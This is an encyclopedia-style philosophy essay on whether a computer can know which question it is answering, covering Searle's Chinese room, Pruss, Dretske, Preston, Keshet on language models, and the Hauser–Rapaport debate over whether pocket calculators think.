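# Whether a Computer Can Know What Question It Is Answering

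## The question, the program and the answer

Whether a computer can know what question it is answering is a problem in the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of computer science. People often talk as if it could, saying that a calculator worked out the bill or that a chatbot knew what a customer was asking. Philosophers disagree about how much of this talk is literally true. Some of the disagreement is about minds and machines, and some arises because "the computer answered my question" can mean several things. A very small program is enough to show how these meanings differ.

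### One run and three questions

A program takes two numbers, multiplies them and prints the product. Someone types 6 and then 7, and the program prints 42. That person may want the floor area of a room six metres by seven. The program would run in exactly the same way if a shopkeeper typed those numbers to price six items at seven dollars each, or if a sailor typed them to find how far a boat goes in six hours at seven miles an hour.

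| Step | Room | Shop | Boat | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a question | What is the floor area? | What do the items cost? | How far does the boat go? | Person |
| Pick a program | Multiplication | Multiplication | Multiplication | Person |
| Encode the inputs | 6 metres, 7 metres: type 6, 7 | 6 items, 7 dollars each: type 6, 7 | 6 hours, 7 miles an hour: type 6, 7 | Person |
| Run the program | 42 | 42 | 42 | Machine |
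| Read the output | 42 square metres | 42 dollars | 42 miles | Person |

The mapping from question to program matches a question someone wants answered with the program, inputs and interpretation of the output that answer it. In this example, the person supplies the whole mapping. To choose multiplication for the floor, the person must know that the area of a rectangle is its length times its width, and the program contains no such knowledge. The person also leaves out the metres or dollars when typing the numbers and adds a unit back when reading the screen. Someone who found the 42 on the screen, or even a complete record of the run, could not tell which of the three questions the person had in mind.

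The machine does some encoding of its own. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, describes the steps in Lisp, a programming language. The computer reads the typed characters, checks that they form a whole number, converts them to binary, calculates, and converts the result back into characters. To multiply 6 by 7, it would convert them to 110 and 111, calculate 101010, and print 42. These conversions change only how a number is written and don't involve what it stands for, such as floors or dollars.

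*Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter by the philosopher Robert Cummins, gives a more exact account of the machine's share. Numbers are not physical states, so no device can literally take in a 6. What an adding machine takes in is a sequence of button presses, and what it gives out is a display. Cummins pictures the situation as London's Tower Bridge. The lower span is the physical process that leads from presses to display, the upper span is the arithmetic that leads from two numbers to their sum, and the uprights are interpretation, which reads the presses and the display as numbers. For a multiplying machine, let g be the function from button presses to displays and I the interpretation. The machine multiplies if

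g(x) = y if and only if ×(I(x)) = I(y).

The display that follows a given set of presses must always stand for the product of the numbers those presses stand for. Cummins imagines an archaeologist who digs up a device and knows from documents that it adds. The archaeologist can turn the handle, but cannot use the device to add anything until they find out how to give inputs and read outputs. This interpretation links the presses and displays only to numbers. Somebody has to supply another to get from the floor to 6 and 7, and from 42 back to square metres.

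Rapaport makes a similar distinction about algorithms. The instruction "do P" gives only a procedure, while "to accomplish goal G, do P" also states its purpose. The three users have the same P but different Gs. Robin Hill, a former student of Rapaport's, argues that a proper algorithm must include the goal because a user needs to understand the task as well as the instructions. Rapaport grants that the goal helps a person following the procedure, but holds that blindly following the procedure is enough to complete the task.

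Following the procedure is enough, at least as long as the procedure fits the goal. If the room turns out to be L-shaped, 42 is still the right product but is no longer the right area. Nobody could find the mistake by inspecting the program, because the mistake is in the mapping between the program and the room. Rapaport once watched a robot drop a block that was out of place while its program kept running as if nothing had gone wrong.

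One procedure can serve two subjects even when the people using it are thinking hard about it. In an earlier version of the same paper, Rapaport retells a story from the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists puzzling over the structure of a molecule. Everything they said made sense as lattice theory, a branch of mathematics, so de Bruijn thought that was their subject and gave them the solution in those terms. They understood it as chemistry, and it solved their problem. De Bruijn and the chemists had different questions in mind, but no one could have told from the reasoning they shared which question each was asking.

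### Four claims

Someone who remarks that a computer answered a question may be making any of these claims:

- The computer produces the answer.
- The computer answers the question.
- The computer knows the answer.
- The computer knows which question it is answering.

The program produces the answer through cause and effect. Running it makes 42 appear, and a person who reads the output correctly has what they wanted. Answering the question takes more, because the output must be a reply to that particular question as well as a string of digits someone can use. Pruss (2009), in *Computers and questions*, uses a similar program that adds numbers to argue that computers never answer questions, and that people use them to find answers.

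On the received view, to know where the car is parked is to know a fact that happens to be the answer, such as that the car is on Elm Street. A machine such as a calculator might then know the answer without grasping the question. Schaffer argues in *Knowing the Answer* that the question is part of what one knows, so one knows that the car is on Elm Street as the answer to the question of where it is. If he is right, anyone who denies that the machine grasps the question must also deny that it knows the answer.

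Knowing which question one is answering includes at least knowing what would count as an answer. The shopkeeper knows that 42 square metres cannot be a price.

Suppose the shopkeeper borrows a pocket calculator from someone who has just used it to work out the area of a floor. The shopkeeper clears it, presses the same keys to work out a bill, and gets the same 42. The calculator has produced a correct answer for both of them. If it had also known that the first question was about a floor and the second about a bill, we would expect some difference between its two runs, but there is none. So a machine can produce the answer to a question without knowing which question it is. The calculator might still know that it is answering a narrower question, "What is six times seven?", both times. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether it knows even that.

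People can also be in the calculator's position. Rapaport recalls teaching a course that covered spreadsheets, which he had never used. His assistant told him to enter numbers in two cells and a certain formula in a third. He did so, not knowing he was adding the numbers until she told him. The correct total would have appeared whether or not he knew. Unlike the spreadsheet, Rapaport could understand what he had been doing once he was told.

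### Aboutness

Questions are about things, so the dispute often concerns a property that philosophers call intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, explains that an intention is just one example of a state with intentionality, like a belief or a judgement, so the word has no special tie to intending to do something.

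A state has original intentionality if it is about something without anyone else having to interpret it. The shopkeeper's belief that the order comes to 42 dollars, for example, is about the order whether or not anybody else learns of the belief. A thing has derived intentionality if it is about something only because people use it or interpret it in a certain way. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a line of ink marks, "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", which is about Napoleon because people with beliefs about Napoleon use it as a sentence of their language. Writers on language models still use this distinction. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which calls original intentionality "intrinsic", leaves open that a physical system could have it, so the definitions alone do not exclude machines.

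The 42 on the calculator looks like a plain case of derived intentionality. One objection is that the 42 might be about money because the calculator is now in a shop, even if its insides make no difference. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) notes that, according to the most popular theories of mental content, what a mental state is about depends partly on the thinker's environment. Dennett and Haugeland give a similar example, in which a vending machine in the United States goes into a certain state whenever it accepts a quarter. Its owners ship it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins of the same size, weight and metal. Accepting a balboa was an error in the United States, whereas accepting an American quarter is an error in Panama, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The surroundings matter because of what the owners and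 customers want from the machine, so its intentionality is still derived.

Many people conclude that no artefact could have original aboutness, which the mind's own representations are thought to have and sentences and maps to lack. They say that an encyclopedia turned into a program that replies to typed questions is still only a tool. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument". They think the most promising approach is to deny the intuition that the mind's representations differ from sentences and maps in this way.

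Even if a computer's answer is about a particular question, the computer may not know what the question is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Grindrod's proposal that a language model's words have intentionality, meaning that they are about something, because the model produces them by using a match between its internal states and the world. The paper objects that Grindrod could be right about the words even if the model has no mental properties at all.

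### Saying that a machine knows

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) proposes two standards for saying that a machine knows, thinks, believes or wants something. Ascribing such a state to a machine is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps people understand how the machine is built, predict its behaviour or repair it. One of McCarthy's test cases is a complaint that a booking machine knows the speaker wants a reservation and can provide one, but won't.

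McCarthy allows that even a thermostat has beliefs. But an ascription also has to distinguish the machine's present state from its other possible states, or from the states of other machines. "The program is waiting for a second number" meets this requirement, but "The calculator knows that this is about a floor" does not, because the calculator is in the same state when the numbers come from the shop. The second ascription therefore seems to fail even by McCarthy's liberal standards.

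Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes to something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. Chalmers suggests extending this notion to a weaker kind of state that does not require a mind. A thermostat then represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. Chalmers also suspects that "belief" covers several notions, so that disputes over which of them is really belief are partly verbal. The same may well be true of "know".

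Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives knowing that Ithaca is in New York State as an example of the first and knowing how to play the piano as an example of the second. A calculator's multiplying does not by itself show that it knows how to multiply. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a clown who tumbles on purpose draws on knowledge of how to tumble, and a clumsy person who trips does not. It would take an argument to show that the calculator is more like the clown. Ryle also held that knowing how is a separate kind of knowledge, while intellectualists hold that it consists in knowing facts of a certain sort. If the intellectualists are right, anyone who says that the calculator knows how to multiply but knows no facts about floors has still granted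 that it knows a fact.

Whether a machine is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that machine, is a further question, and philosophers disagree about whether it belongs here. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, agree on leaving it out. Hauser's reason is that we can each check for consciousness only in ourselves, so anyone who made it the test of thinking would have to doubt whether other people think. He suspects that John Searle, a critic of machine understanding, tacitly relies on consciousness when he says that a computer's symbols mean something to us but nothing to the computer. Chalmers treats consciousness as a harder problem than belief or desire because it is less clear how facts about a system's workings could explain facts about its experience.

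Four views recur in the debate. The first is that people answer questions, using computers as instruments, so a computer no more knows the question than a ruler does. The second is that calculating is a kind of thinking, so anything that calculates thinks, including a pocket calculator. The third is that a machine's symbols can have meaning because of how the machine works or how it is connected with the world, regardless of what its users take them to mean. The fourth is that knowing the question requires self-reflection, which is a system's ability to represent its own task, reasoning and limits and to use that representation in what it does.

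## The view that people answer questions and computers are their instruments

People who think of computers as instruments hold that the person using a calculator does all the answering. They deny that the calculator answers even the narrow question of what six times seven is, just as a tape measure doesn't answer questions about curtains. Others might say that it does answer that question, even though it cannot tell whether it is working out a shopkeeper's bill or the area of a floor.

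### Which question did the program answer?

The philosopher Alexander Pruss makes the case with a program of three lines in BASIC, a simple programming language. The first line takes in a number, the second takes in another, and the third prints their sum. Pruss types 5 and presses Enter, types 7 and presses Enter, and the screen shows 12. Most people would say that the computer has answered the question "What is 5 + 7?" Pruss calls this projection. Someone who remembers the inputs can infer from the marks on the screen that 5 + 7 = 12, but they could just as well have run the program to answer a different question:

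- Which numeral do we write for the sum of 5 and 7?
- What do we get if we convert 5 and 7 to binary, add them and convert the result back to decimal?
- Does the Enter key work?

A numeral differs from the number it stands for. The Romans wrote XII where we write 12, but both numerals stand for the number twelve. A sign painter may need only the numeral. The question about binary is about a procedure, and the one about the Enter key has nothing to do with arithmetic, so any two numbers would do for the test. Even whether the output is correct depends on what the user wanted to know. If a bug makes the program print 13, a user who wanted the sum gets a wrong answer, but one who was testing the key still learns correctly that it works.

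Pruss thinks the list of possible questions is infinite, and that which of them we take the computer to be answering is "completely up to us". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The same run of the program fits any number of different questions.
2. Nothing in the program makes one of them the question it is answering. Only the user's purpose picks one out.
3. A thing answers a question only if it is determinate which question it is answering, meaning that the facts about the thing settle on one question and not another, whatever its users have in mind.
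4. So the program does not answer a question. The user finds an answer with its help.
5. No added complexity would make it determinate which question a program is answering.
6. So no computer answers a determinate question.

Pruss does not state the premise about what answering requires, but he needs something like it. Someone could reject it and say that a computer answers whatever question its user has in mind, just as a railway timetable answers a traveller's question about when the next train leaves. Pruss could probably accept this as a way of talking, since nobody thinks the timetable knows what the traveller is asking.

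The weakest premise is the one about added complexity. Pruss needs it to get from three lines of BASIC to every possible computer, but his only support for it is that the alternative seems very implausible. Added complexity can at least rule out some of the questions. If we extended the program to prompt the user for what the numbers measure and then print "12 dollars" or "12 metres", a run about money would no longer be the same as a run about length. Pruss could reply that "dollars" is just another string of characters, which is about money only because people read it that way. But this assumes that a computer's symbols have only the meaning people give them, which his post doesn't argue for. Fred Dretske and John Searle both argued for something close to it in the 1980s.

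### Why Dretske denies that computers add

Dretske, an American philosopher, held in *Machines and the mental* (1985) that even the most sophisticated computers of the time lacked something essential to being a rational agent, though he did not think it was emotion or a body. In a passage that Hauser quotes in his exchange with Rapaport, Dretske remarks that we don't deny that someone can love because they can't do differential calculus. By the same reasoning, a computer's never having felt nausea or indigestion is no reason to deny that it can solve problems. He also wrote that if a computer really has even the ability to add, the barriers between mind and machine have been breached, and we have no reason to think they will keep machines from having other mental abilities.

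Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, begins by distinguishing what agents do with instruments from what the instruments do. When a gardener prunes a rose, the shears open and close, but the gardener does the pruning. Similarly, when a shopkeeper uses a calculator, its circuits change state, but the shopkeeper works out the bill. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues more generally that machines cannot act at all. If this is right, and answering a question is an act, then computers never answer questions.

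Dretske argues that a calculator's own operation is not addition. The machine manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. If someone replaced the digits on the keys and the display with the names of colours, the circuits would work exactly as before, but an observer would have no reason to call what they do addition. On Robert Cummins's account, a device multiplies if there is an interpretation under which its displays always stand for the right products. Dretske requires more, arguing that symbols carry information only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them, and that the calculator's symbols matter only to its users.

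*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) quotes Dretske on what computers lack. Dretske says they have no access to the meaning of their symbols or to the things the symbols represent. He adds that if a symbol's meaning depends on our purposes, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does with the symbol. He did think a machine's symbols could gain a meaning of their own through the right connections with the world, but Hauser suspects that a calculator could meet this standard just by counting its own key presses.

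Dennett objects that Dretske confuses whether a symbol means something to a system with whether the system can recognise that it does. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for its adoptive parents' attention. Dennett thinks the behaviour has that meaning for the chick, even though the chick has no inkling of this purpose. If he is right, a calculator's symbols might mean numbers to the calculator even though it could never recognise that they do. That would be a reason to doubt Dretske's claim that computers don't add, but it would not show that the calculator knows which sum it is doing.

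### Getting the result without the activity

John Preston, a philosopher at the University of Reading, points out in *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?* that we say mousetraps catch mice and dishwashers wash the crockery, and usually nobody is misled. He calls some of these machines "replacing-technologies", which bring about the result of a human activity without the activity taking place. After a dishwasher has run, the plates are clean, but nobody has washed them by hand. Computers do the same for calculating and reasoning. When a computer outputs 42, some process produced that answer, but not the one people used to go through to get it.

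On this account, the name "computer" is an accident. When Alan Turing was writing about machine intelligence, a computer was a person who did computations. Preston suggests that if the new machines had been given a name like "EDMs", for electronic digital machines, we would happily think of them as devices that computers use. Pruss holds that the user finds the answer by means of the machine, but Preston allows that nobody may have calculated anything, so even calling computers "things that people compute with" might not be strictly accurate.

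Preston also argues for the premise that Pruss left unsupported. We can break down whatever a computer does into steps such as scanning a square on a tape, erasing a symbol and writing another. These steps are purely mechanical and are not about anything. Human actions break down into simpler actions too, but Preston says the simpler ones are still intentional. A more complex computer only performs more of the mechanical steps, and he concludes that no number of them will yield thought.

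Much of Preston's argument depends on what counts as a part of an action. Signing a cheque consists of picking up a pen and writing a name, both of which a person does on purpose. It also consists of muscles contracting and nerve cells firing, which aren't about cheques or anything else. Preston has to say that the contractions and firings are not parts of the action in the relevant sense. But then someone who thinks computers calculate can say the same about scanning squares and erasing symbols.

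### The man in the Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer that he did not, though the story doesn't say. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers took this to mean that the computer literally understood the story.

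Searle asks us to imagine him locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and for choosing which symbols to send back in response to the third batch. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third "questions", or that they call what he sends back "answers to the questions". Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his replies are as good as a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

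Searle's main conclusion is that running a program is never enough for understanding, since he could run any program for Chinese and understand nothing. For the question of what a computer knows about its task, the details of what he doesn't know matter more. He doesn't know what the slips mean, that they contain questions, or that anyone will read his replies as answers. For all he can tell, he might be sorting patterns. Searle adds that the same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. The two sets of replies look equally good from outside, but he knows that someone is asking him about a hamburger only when the questions are in English.

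People had described this kind of ignorance before Searle. In 1948 Turing wrote of a chess program for a "paper machine", a set of instructions that a person carries out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that this person would not need to know that the game was chess, or even that it was a game. The entry also describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

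Searle's argument does not depend on Pruss's. Pruss says that nothing about the program determines which question it is answering. In the Chinese room, the people outside know which question they asked, and the reply is a correct answer to it, but the man inside has no idea what the question was. So even if Pruss is wrong and a computer's output can answer one definite question, it would not follow that the computer knows what that question is.

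### Does the whole room know?

According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the system as a whole understands the story. A supporter of this reply can accept everything Searle says about the man's ignorance and still hold that the system knows what the questions on the slips mean.

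Searle replies by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does all the work in his head. He could even work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in the man, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

As stated, this inference is not very secure, because a part can have an ability that the whole lacks. One member of a committee may speak Portuguese even though the committee as a whole does not. Some defenders of the reply say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle answers that the two are not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, that it is being asked questions about them, and that it is answering as best it can by drawing inferences from them. The Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle"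 is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

This is a useful description of what it takes to know the question. But defenders of the reply would not accept that the Chinese subsystem knows so little. The man sees squiggles when he looks at the symbols, and the two sides disagree about whether the subsystem is in the same position. Searle makes a similar complaint about his opponents, arguing that their only ground for saying the subsystem understands is that it turns the right inputs into the right outputs. His example was meant to show that this isn't enough. He adds that we can also describe the stomach as processing information, though nobody wants to say it understands anything.

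The encyclopedia entry describes an opposing thought experiment by David Cole. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and fully aware of what it is doing. These neurons would find it hard to believe that their joint activity amounted to understanding English, yet Cole does understand English. His example is a reason not to treat the man's ignorance as good evidence about the system, but it doesn't show that the system understands.

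Searle makes the same point about arithmetic. Someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" and the computer prints "4", but it has no idea that the "4" means 4, or that it means anything. He insists that the symbols have no interpretation at all to the computer, and that "all the computer has is more symbols." He distinguishes this from the ignorance of a clerk who can read every form but hasn't heard what the forms are for. If Searle is right, then Pruss was right about added complexity, since a longer program would only add more symbols that the computer could not interpret.

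Searle allows that a machine could know what someone has asked it. He counts brains as machines, and he accepts that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could understand a question. But he denies that running the right program could be enough to give it those powers. He thinks we say that adding machines know how to add because "our tools are extensions of our purposes", and we find it natural to describe them in terms that fit ourselves.

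### Language models as instruments

Chatbots look like a harder case for the instrument view than calculators, because the user types in the question itself. But the engineer Joseph Keshet argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the aboutness of a language model's output is derived. This is one step in his main argument, that these models cannot bear moral responsibility.

Keshet compares a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the room is colder than 22°C, the thermometer is malfunctioning, but it has not made a mistake, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who built it and read it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They are trained to predict the next piece of text, which in Keshet's view teaches them statistical patterns in how words are used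 but not what the words mean. Some models also take in images or sound, but Keshet thinks text still dominates what they produce, and cites their tendency to describe things that are not there. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, which Keshet regards as more of the same prediction. A model may generate several solutions and select the most common one without treating anything in them as a reason.

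Parts of this are less convincing than Searle's argument. A language model that produces a false sentence may be working as its makers intended, unlike a faulty thermometer. The claim about images depends on how well particular models use them, and a better model could make it false. Searle's argument doesn't have this weakness because he assumes that the replies are perfect, so the quality of a chatbot's answers alone can't show whether he is right.

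### Whether the argument also applies to people

Dretske, Searle and Keshet all assume that people's thoughts have original intentionality, but Dennett disagrees. He imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and hibernates inside a giant robot built to keep its passenger alive until 2401. The robot must find energy, avoid danger, make plans and deal with other robots, all without help, and it may develop projects that its designer never foresaw. Defenders of original intentionality have to say that its plans are about things only in a derived sense, because it exists to serve its passenger. But Dennett argues that, on the biologist Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution, we are "survival machines" for our genes in much the same way, so if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too. He accepts the consequence that when two interpretations of what someone means are equally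 well supported, there may be no further fact about which is right.

A commenter on Pruss's post raised a similar worry in simpler terms, asking why the same argument would not apply to anyone we ask a question. Suppose we ask a friend what 5 + 7 is and the friend says "twelve". We could use that sound to find the sum, to learn the English word for it, or to check that the friend is awake. If the computer answered no question because we could use its output in different ways, then it seems the friend answered no question either.

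Pruss replies that the philosopher W. V. Quine thought just that about other speakers. Pruss thinks that someone with a non-naturalistic theory of mind, on which the mind is more than the physical processes that science describes, may be able to avoid the conclusion. Such a person can suppose that other people's assertions are at least moderately likely to have the same kinds of causes as their own. Assertions typically come from beliefs, and on this theory a belief may not need anyone to interpret it. The friend's "twelve" would then come from a belief that was already about the sum. Pruss concedes that working this out "isn't going to be easy for anyone". Searle could not use this defence, since he holds that intentionality is a biological phenomenon like digestion or photosynthesis.

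Pruss thinks the computer is the easier case because we know it is made of electronic parts and software, whereas on a non-naturalistic view we have no such grasp of what makes up a mind. This knowledge helps only if a complete list of a thing's parts would show whether it had beliefs. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. He said that a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception, and concluded that perception must belong to something without parts. Anyone who believes that people think with their brains has to accept that a visitor to an enlarged brain would find nothing to explain a perception there either.

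## The view that calculators calculate and therefore think

At a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in Chicago in April 1991, the philosopher Larry Hauser argued that his pocket calculator thinks. Rapaport replied to him there, and Hauser and Rapaport later put out both papers together with Hauser's answer. Hauser calls the calculator Cal, and his argument is short:

1. Calculating is thinking.
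2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Hauser uses "calculating" to mean doing arithmetic, including percentages and square roots. His first premise is that whatever calculates thinks. He doesn't claim that whatever thinks calculates, because his cat knows where her food bowl is but can't add. The first premise looks obvious because someone working out a bill in their head is plainly thinking, and Hauser calls calculation a paradigm case of thinking. The second premise, that calculators calculate, looks obvious because we all talk as if they add, subtract, multiply and divide. If both premises are true, it follows that calculators think, which most people would deny.

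Hauser thinks we should trust the premises and give up the intuition that calculators don't think. He suspects that the intuition comes from theory, and perhaps from theology. René Descartes denied that any animal has a mind, arguing that we would have no reason to credit only some animals with minds, and that oysters and sponges are "too imperfect for this to be credible". Hauser suggests that people reason about computers in a similar way, denying that any computer has a mind because pocket calculators might then have one too, which seems absurd. He also finds it ironic that philosophers used to deny that animals had minds because animals couldn't do things like mathematics, while many now deny that computers have minds because computers lack the emotions and senses that animals have.

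An argument of this form can still fail if a word changes meaning from one premise to the next. For example, banks lend money and a river has banks, but it doesn't follow that a river has something that lends money. In most of the objections Hauser considers, critics accuse him of a similar mistake with the word "calculates". They grant that Cal displays the right digits but say that real calculating also requires consciousness, autonomy, intentionality or a unified mind.

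### Four objections and one rule

Hauser answers these objections with a general rule. We should reject any proposed test of thinking if it implies that people don't think, or that we can't tell whether they do, in cases where we believe we know well enough that they do. Hauser also argues that critics must apply the same test to people and machines, because if they apply it only to machines, they assume what they set out to prove.

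Another objection is that Cal doesn't really calculate unless it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be Cal. Hauser replies that this test would make us doubt other people's minds too. Searle had mocked people who reply this way for pretending to be under anaesthetic. Hauser answers that he isn't denying that anyone is conscious, only asking critics to apply their test consistently.

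A critic could use the test consistently and still treat Cal differently from people. Other people have brains like mine and behave as I do, so I have some reason to think they are conscious, but much less reason to think a calculator is. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, says that Searle's later answer to the problem is just this traditional argument from analogy, and that Searle weakens it by playing down the evidence of behaviour. Even so, the analogy gives more reason to distinguish people from calculators than Hauser's rule suggests. A better reply may be that nobody has shown that calculating requires consciousness.

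People often say that computers lack autonomy because they only do what we tell them to do. Hauser asks how we know that people are any freer. If we know it by introspection, each of us knows it only about ourselves, and the problem of other minds arises again. If introspection is not good evidence, we can't be sure even of our own freedom. Hauser is more confident that he and other people have beliefs and desires than he is of any theory of free will, so he won't make his view that people have them depend on such a theory.

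Rapaport agrees and adds that our make-up limits what we can do, just as a calculator's does. He also denies that calculators do only what their makers had in mind. On many calculators, you can raise a number to a power by entering it, pressing the multiplication key and then pressing the equals key repeatedly, though the instructions often don't mention this. This shows that a calculator can surprise its users, but few people would take that to mean it has a will of its own.

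Hauser thinks that Searle's version of the objection from intentionality risks becoming the objection from consciousness, because Searle offers no public way to check whether symbols mean something to a system. He prefers Dretske's version, which says that computers lack the right causal connections between signs and what they signify. A person's belief that dogs are animals came from seeing and hearing dogs, or at least such sights and sounds could prompt it. A computer might store the same information as a line of code without ever having had contact with a dog.

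Hauser objects that this would make some people's words meaningless. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, that red is a colour, and that colour is related to sight roughly as tone is to hearing. Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood, used many words for things she could neither see nor hear. If Dretske were right, Hauser says, most of the words in her books would have meant nothing to her, or much less than they mean to us. Rapaport replies that Keller did have causal connections with the world through touch. Hauser allows that a person may need some such connections to mean anything at all, so Keller's case supports only the weaker claim that a word can have meaning for someone who cannot directly perceive what it stands for.

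His example of numerals is better suited to a calculator. Nobody can see the number two, and it doesn't cause anything. At most, Dretske could require that someone who means two by "2" be able to count things with the numeral. But a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, or the times they carried a digit while adding in their head. So Hauser thinks counting key presses would be enough for the binary numeral 10 to mean two to Cal.

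Rapaport points out that Cal is only a pocket calculator and can't count key presses. He suggests a different defence, that Cal connects numerals with numbers. The numerals are on the buttons and the display, while the numbers are structures inside the machine. Similarly, the plus key sets off addition. But he concedes that the internal structures may be numerals too. If so, Cal only connects some numerals with others, which is close to what Searle had said.

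The last objection, about unity, is that Cal does only one thing that looks like thinking, while a thinker needs many connected mental abilities. Hauser considers this and the intentionality objection the most serious. Requiring some flexibility would rule out Cal without ruling out Helen Keller or anyone else. But it might not rule out Hauser's laptop, which he calls Sparky, because people can program it to do many different things.

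Hauser thinks that if someone programmed Sparky to do the same arithmetic as Cal by the same procedures, it would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can do other things too. He challenges his opponents to say how many other abilities a calculator would need, which ones, and why. Cal also doesn't have to add the way people usually do. Hauser thinks it is enough that he could follow Cal's procedure by hand and would be calculating if he did.

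One could meet the challenge by arguing that higher mental abilities depend on lower ones. Searle holds that perception and intentional action evolved before language, and someone might infer that nothing can do arithmetic unless it can perceive. In his 1997 paper, Hauser replies that calculators can just as well be used as evidence against this theory. If they do arithmetic without perceiving anything, then arithmetic doesn't require perception. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that the abilities come in a fixed order, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that calculators do arithmetic.

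### Minimal and maximal thinking

When Rapaport first read Hauser's paper, he thought it was obviously wrong, but his colleagues convinced him that it was right. In his comments, he tries to explain both reactions by separating different meanings of "calculate" and "think".

"Calculate" might mean doing arithmetic or computing in general, which covers anything a computer program can do. With the broader meaning, the first premise would imply that a program thinks when it sorts a mailing list. Rapaport knows of nobody who believes this. Many people in cognitive science, including Rapaport, hold that all thinking is computing, but that doesn't imply that all computing is thinking. So the argument needs the narrower meaning, which Hauser confirms he intended.

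"Thinking" can mean anything from having at least one mental ability (minimal thinking) to having all or most of them (maximal thinking). Rapaport treats maximal thinking as roughly equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse in writing so well that a judge can't tell it from a person.

Rapaport says that if Hauser means minimal thinking, his argument is "sound but unastounding". He compares it to the claim that thermostats have beliefs, which he accepts in a very weak sense of "belief". If Hauser means maximal thinking, the first premise is false. A machine could do arithmetic and fail the Turing test, and another could pass the test without being able to do arithmetic.

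Rapaport thinks that two of the four objections to the claim that Cal is a maximal thinker succeed. One is the objection from intentionality. Cal lacks a full theory of arithmetic, and we can't reasonably say that it knows what adding is, what the number 1 is, or how that number is related to the numeral "1". He adds that it can't set its own problems or interpret its own output. The other is the objection from unity, which he thinks also applies to Sparky. Word processing isn't a mental ability, and Sparky's programs are unrelated, so adding a word processor to a calculator doesn't bring it any closer to having a mind.

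Whether the minimal conclusion is astounding depends on who hears it. Hauser answers that Searle and Dretske deny even that a calculator adds, so they would reject the claim that it has one mental ability. He seems to be right. Rapaport asks on what basis anyone could deny that Cal calculates. He considers the suggestion that only a person using Cal calculates, as we might say of someone using an abacus, and rejects it because he thinks that anything that carries out an algorithm for calculating is calculating. But anyone who holds that only the user calculates would deny this, and Rapaport gives no further argument for it.

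They also disagree about the ordinary meaning of "think". Hauser says it is a general word for any of several activities, and cites a dictionary entry that mentions judging, inferring, intending and deciding, among others. Rapaport replies that such a definition joins its items with "and", so a thinker has to do all of them. This is a strange way to read a dictionary, since an entry for "travel" might mention driving, sailing and flying, but someone who has only ever driven has still travelled. Rapaport has a better case with Descartes, who described a thinking thing as one that doubts, understands, wills, imagines and perceives. Hauser accepts that Descartes meant a thinker to be capable of all of these.

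### From Cal to a piece of cardboard

If Cal thinks, we can ask how much simpler a device could be and still think. Rapaport imagines a series of them:

- Cal Jr. can add, but can't subtract, multiply or divide.
- MiniCal can add only 2 and 3.
- MicroCal is just a card, with the sum "2 + 3 =" on the front and the answer "5" on the back. Rapaport says that people attribute this example to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.
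- NanoCal is a piece of paper with "2 + 3 = 5" written on it.

By Hauser's reasoning, Cal Jr. thinks, because adding is part of calculating. Rapaport expects us to be less sure about MiniCal, though he says it would be consistent with Hauser's argument to accept that it thinks too. He then asks about a book of mathematical tables, the text of Cal's program and an encyclopedia. He is tempted to say that we cross a boundary somewhere after MiniCal. He tentatively places it between dynamic systems (physical devices that carry out programs) and static ones such as cards, books and program texts.

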